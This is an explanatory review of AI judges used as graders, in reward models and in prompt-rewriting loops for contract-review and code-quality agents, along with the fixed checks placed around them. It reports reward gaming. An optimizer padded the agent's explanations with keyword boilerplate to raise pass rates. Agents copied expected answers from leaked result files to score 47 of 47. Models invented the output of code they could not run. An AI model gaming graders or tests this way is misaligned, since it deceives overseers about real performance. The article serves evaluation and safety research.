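The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Arena-Hard is a general test of answer quality, while InfoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model follows instructions. The FollowBench figure is its stricter score.

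| Training reward | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Loophole repairs, no veto | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Loophole repairs with veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Loophole repairs with veto, no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| Full method | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

All three scores were higher with the veto than with the same kind of rule averaged into the total. The differences are small, and the comparison seems to rest on one training run per version. The rules may also have differed between versions, since the judge writes them in response to each model's answers. The full method's larger gains come from adding criteria that distinguish good answers from better ones.

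The fourth row shows the risk when the judge has no reference answers. It was worse at recognising loopholes, and two of the three scores fell below those for the fixed rubric. Li and colleagues had two stronger models audit the judge's decisions. Both agreed with 95.2% of the decisions made with a reference answer, but with only 65.3% of those made without one. People who checked 200 cases agreed at similar rates, 99.1% and 67.1%. In a plain average, a mistaken rule would lower a good answer's score on only one criterion among many, whereas a mistaken veto takes away its whole reward.

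## Code and contract review: AI judges inside self-improving agents

Developers can improve an AI agent without retraining it by having a language model rewrite the agent's instructions and keeping the versions that score best. If an AI judge supplies the scores, the judge's errors can end up in the instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of improving agents this way on contract review, legal compliance and code quality. It is a field report with uneven evidence. Its findings about what the judge overvalued rest on a handful of cases, while those about output order and leaked answers come from before-and-after scores, each from a single run. All the models belong to one proprietary family, so other models may not share these faults.

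### How the two loops work

The first loop, PROCTOR, improves agents that review documents. It divides the work among four AI roles:

- The Critic reads the cases that the agent failed and diagnoses the cause.
- The Optimizer drafts a small edit to the agent's instructions.
- The Teacher reviews the text of the edit, for example to see whether it would help beyond the test cases.
- The Orchestrator runs the tests and applies approved edits. It is the only role with access to files and tools.

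The Orchestrator keeps an edit if the agent's pass rate doesn't fall, and an AI judge helps determine it. In two of the nine document-review suites, the judge decides whether the agent's findings satisfy a written statement of what they should contain. In the other seven, code compares the agent's classification and flagged passage with a human reviewer's, and the judge compares the agent's reasons with the reviewer's.

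The second loop improves an AI judge that rates code quality from 1 to 5. Another model rewrites the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to reference scores for 54 software directories. Senior engineers scored 15 of these, and a model tuned to match the engineers scored the other 39.

Only this second loop produces a number to compare with a person's, so Wahi could see there that the judge scored too generously. In document review, people found the errors by reading individual verdicts and auditing suspicious results.

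### Clean code with serious defects

Wahi reports that the code judge gave too much credit for conventional names, clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that matter only when the code runs. The paper gives three examples. A backend service allocated memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would crash the service under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while the human expert gave it 1. An interface component that never closed its event subscriptions got 4 overall from the judge and 2 from the expert. A library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error got 4 from the judge, which described the error handling as defensive.

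In the third example, the judge detected the error-handling code but treated a fault as a merit, which is worse than penalising the fault too lightly. The other two examples don't show whether the judge failed to detect the defect or detected it and discounted it.

An accident in an early prototype suggests that the judge was generous overall. The optimizer replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning usable scores, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. This constant score was slightly more accurate than the original judge. It reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92 points, because the judge had given many 4s and 5s, while the human average was closer to 3. The loop therefore adopted the broken prompt.

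None of this shows that tidy presentation caused the generosity. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested for such effects by changing how programs looked but not what they did. AI judges then decided whether each program solved its task. The table shows, for three of the judges, the share of incorrect Python programs each accepted.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
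|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 36.5% | 19.3% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 49.0% | 48.2% | 34.7% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 39.2% | 39.8% | 18.7% |
| Variable names replaced with random letters | 44.6% | 48.2% | 31.0% |

A comment claiming the code was correct made all three judges more lenient. Meaningless variable names did too, although they should have made the judges stricter if the judges were rewarding tidy naming. These judges are several generations old, so the effect sizes may not apply to current models.

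### The 36-month term and the semicolon

In one contract-compliance suite, an agent reviewed a clause with two faults. One sentence set an initial term of 36 months with automatic renewal. Wahi calls this illegal and says it exceeded the limits in the playbook, the rules for the review. The other fault was a stray semicolon in a fragment about the notice period. The agent correctly flagged the sentence on term and renewal as the main violation, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging the fragment with the semicolon. A human expert who reviewed the verdict concluded that the judge had treated a typo as more important than a three-year commitment.

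A judge that passes a 28-word message under a 15-word limit has missed the violation or penalised it too little. In the contract case, the judge detected a real but trivial omission and let it outweigh a correct and important finding. In effect, it made the wrong condition a requirement for passing. The judge needs a reliable way to rank errors by severity, which Wahi lists as an unsolved problem. Better detection wouldn't fix this, and might lead the judge to fail even more answers over punctuation.

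This is a single incident, and the judge may not have been the only cause. Wahi's account doesn't include the reference answer for the case. Another case, in a suite of 47 contract tests, had a faulty reference answer that required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. If the semicolon case had a similar fault, the judge was following an incorrect reference answer.

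### What a loop does with a consistent error

Random errors often do limited harm in training because good answers still earn more on average. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 20% of bad answers and wrongly fails 20% of good ones, regardless of what they contain. Good answers then earn an average of 0.8 and bad ones 0.2. In general,

gap in average reward = 1 − false pass rate − false fail rate

The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so the model learns more slowly but in the same direction. If the grader instead passes every answer that contains a certain phrase, the model can earn full reward by learning to include that phrase.

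Wahi's optimizer found a shortcut of this kind. The AI judge grading the agent's explanations favoured certain keywords, so the optimizer had the agent begin every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but Wahi says the agent became no better at finding defects.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by training small models on decimal arithmetic and adding faults to a perfect checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. Consistent false passes did more damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that accuracy reached 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% when any answer containing "Certainly" passed, and 0.6% when any answer containing "python" did. Models that learned to write "Certainly" still mostly did the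 arithmetic correctly. Those rewarded for "python" learned to write code they couldn't run and to invent its output.

The initial error rate didn't predict the damage. In another run, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant almost all correct answers. Training still recovered, in one case because the model switched to Chinese.

Gupta and Joshi found a similar pattern across 58 studies, with some exceptions. One Llama model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped at random.

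Random error can also mislead a loop that rewrites prompts, because the loop tends to keep versions that scored well by luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found that the final scores of such loops overstated accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Most of Wahi's suites have fewer than 20 cases. Rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by at most one case, but edits could still happen to suit those particular cases. More test cases reduce this kind of error, but they don't correct a judge's preference for certain keywords, which applies to every new case.

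A wrong label can do similar damage. A data-import bug marked an agreement as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent had correctly reported the omission, but the optimizer treated the report as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

### Putting the reasons before the score

Wahi tried to fix the code judge by rewriting its rubric. Over four rounds, the optimizer tightened the definitions, limited the scores of code with known defects, and added an instruction for the judge to verify its reasoning. The judge matched the reference score on 25 of the 54 directories before these changes and on 23 to 25 after them.

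In the next round, the rubric stayed the same but the judge had to write its reasons before its score. A language model writes from left to right, so reasons written after the score can't influence it. Matches rose from 23 to 28, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points.

This comparison is measured but small. Wahi highlights the rise from 42.6% to 51.9%, which starts from the worst of the earlier rounds. The gain over the original prompt is three directories. Even if all five changes since the previous round were improvements, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 6% of the time. Most of the reference scores also came from a model, so part of the gain may reflect closer agreement with another model.

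Having the judges reason step by step before giving a verdict doesn't remove the bias either. Moon and colleagues tried this, and the "correct code" comment still swayed the judges.

### Checks that can overrule an AI grader

Wahi's main recommendation is to surround the AI graders with fixed rules that they can't override.

| Check | Where it sits | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Around the agent during testing | Access to saved answers and other files |
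| Restricted roles | Around the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher | Reading files or applying an edit directly |
| Rules for edits | Before the Teacher's review | Too many changes or examples, instructions to use tools, and edits that break the prompt or its output format |
| Held-out cases | After each test run | Nothing directly, but they warn of overfitting |
| Canary case | Inside the test suite | Acceptance of a perfect score before an audit |
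| Retest | After an edit | Keeping an edit that lowers the pass rate |

A canary is a case that an agent can pass only by cheating. The faulty full-stop case served as one by accident. Agents scored 47 out of 47 by finding files of earlier results and copying the expected answers, including the answer to that case. Without the files and tools, they passed 32. Across six suites, scores of 100% fell to between 35.3% and 88.9%. Some of that drop may have come from losing the tools, since in one baseline the agent timed out on four cases while trying to open a reference file.

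Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of editing. Six were edits that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two were edits with more examples than the rule allowed, and the Optimizer's own instructions had set a higher limit. The count also includes the placeholder rubric, although Wahi says elsewhere that the loop adopted it and only a human audit caught it.

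There is little evidence that the resulting edits help on new cases. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for editing and by 10.5 points on the 19 held out. Wahi considers this unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases.

These rules protect the loop around the judge but don't correct the judge's verdicts. The retest compares two pass rates mechanically, but both rates depend partly on those verdicts. If the judge fails agents for ignoring semicolons, an edit that makes the agent look for punctuation could raise the pass rate and satisfy every fixed check.

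To counter leniency, Wahi proposes a separate AI role that looks for serious defects and sets a fixed cap on the score when it finds one. A confirmed memory leak, for example, would limit the robustness score to 2, however tidy the code. Nobody has tested this design yet, and it still depends on a model to confirm the leak.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Fixed checks make mistakes of their own. In Wahi's compliance suites, the passage an agent flags counts as correct only if

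shared words / all distinct words in either passage ≥ 0.5

An agent that quotes only the 18 relevant words from a reference passage of 40 distinct words scores 0.45 and fails. Code tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests taken from real projects may reject valid solutions because developers wrote them for one specific change.

Code tests can also accept faulty work. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. For 28.5% of those tasks, the attack found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect.

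METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a fuller review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 tasks from two open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the projects' own tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 submissions, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. The reviewers estimated that fixing a submission that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, compared with 1.3 hours for a person to do an average task from scratch.

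In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models without knowing who had written them. They would not have merged roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. That figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

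The maintainers rejected some code for poor style. They counted good style as part of the job, but the tests didn't check it. They rejected other code because it broke something else or didn't solve the problem, so the tests had missed functional faults too. Unlike human contributors, the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

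*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that combines tests with maintainers' standards. A change scores zero if it has any "blocker", a fault that would stop a maintainer from merging it. Otherwise the score is a weighted sum that includes an AI judge's marks for code quality. One check runs the agent's new tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. This catches tests that would pass whether or not the agent had fixed anything.

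One task asks for a new function to handle all warning messages. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, so a test of the output would pass. The maintainers made this a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of that warning.
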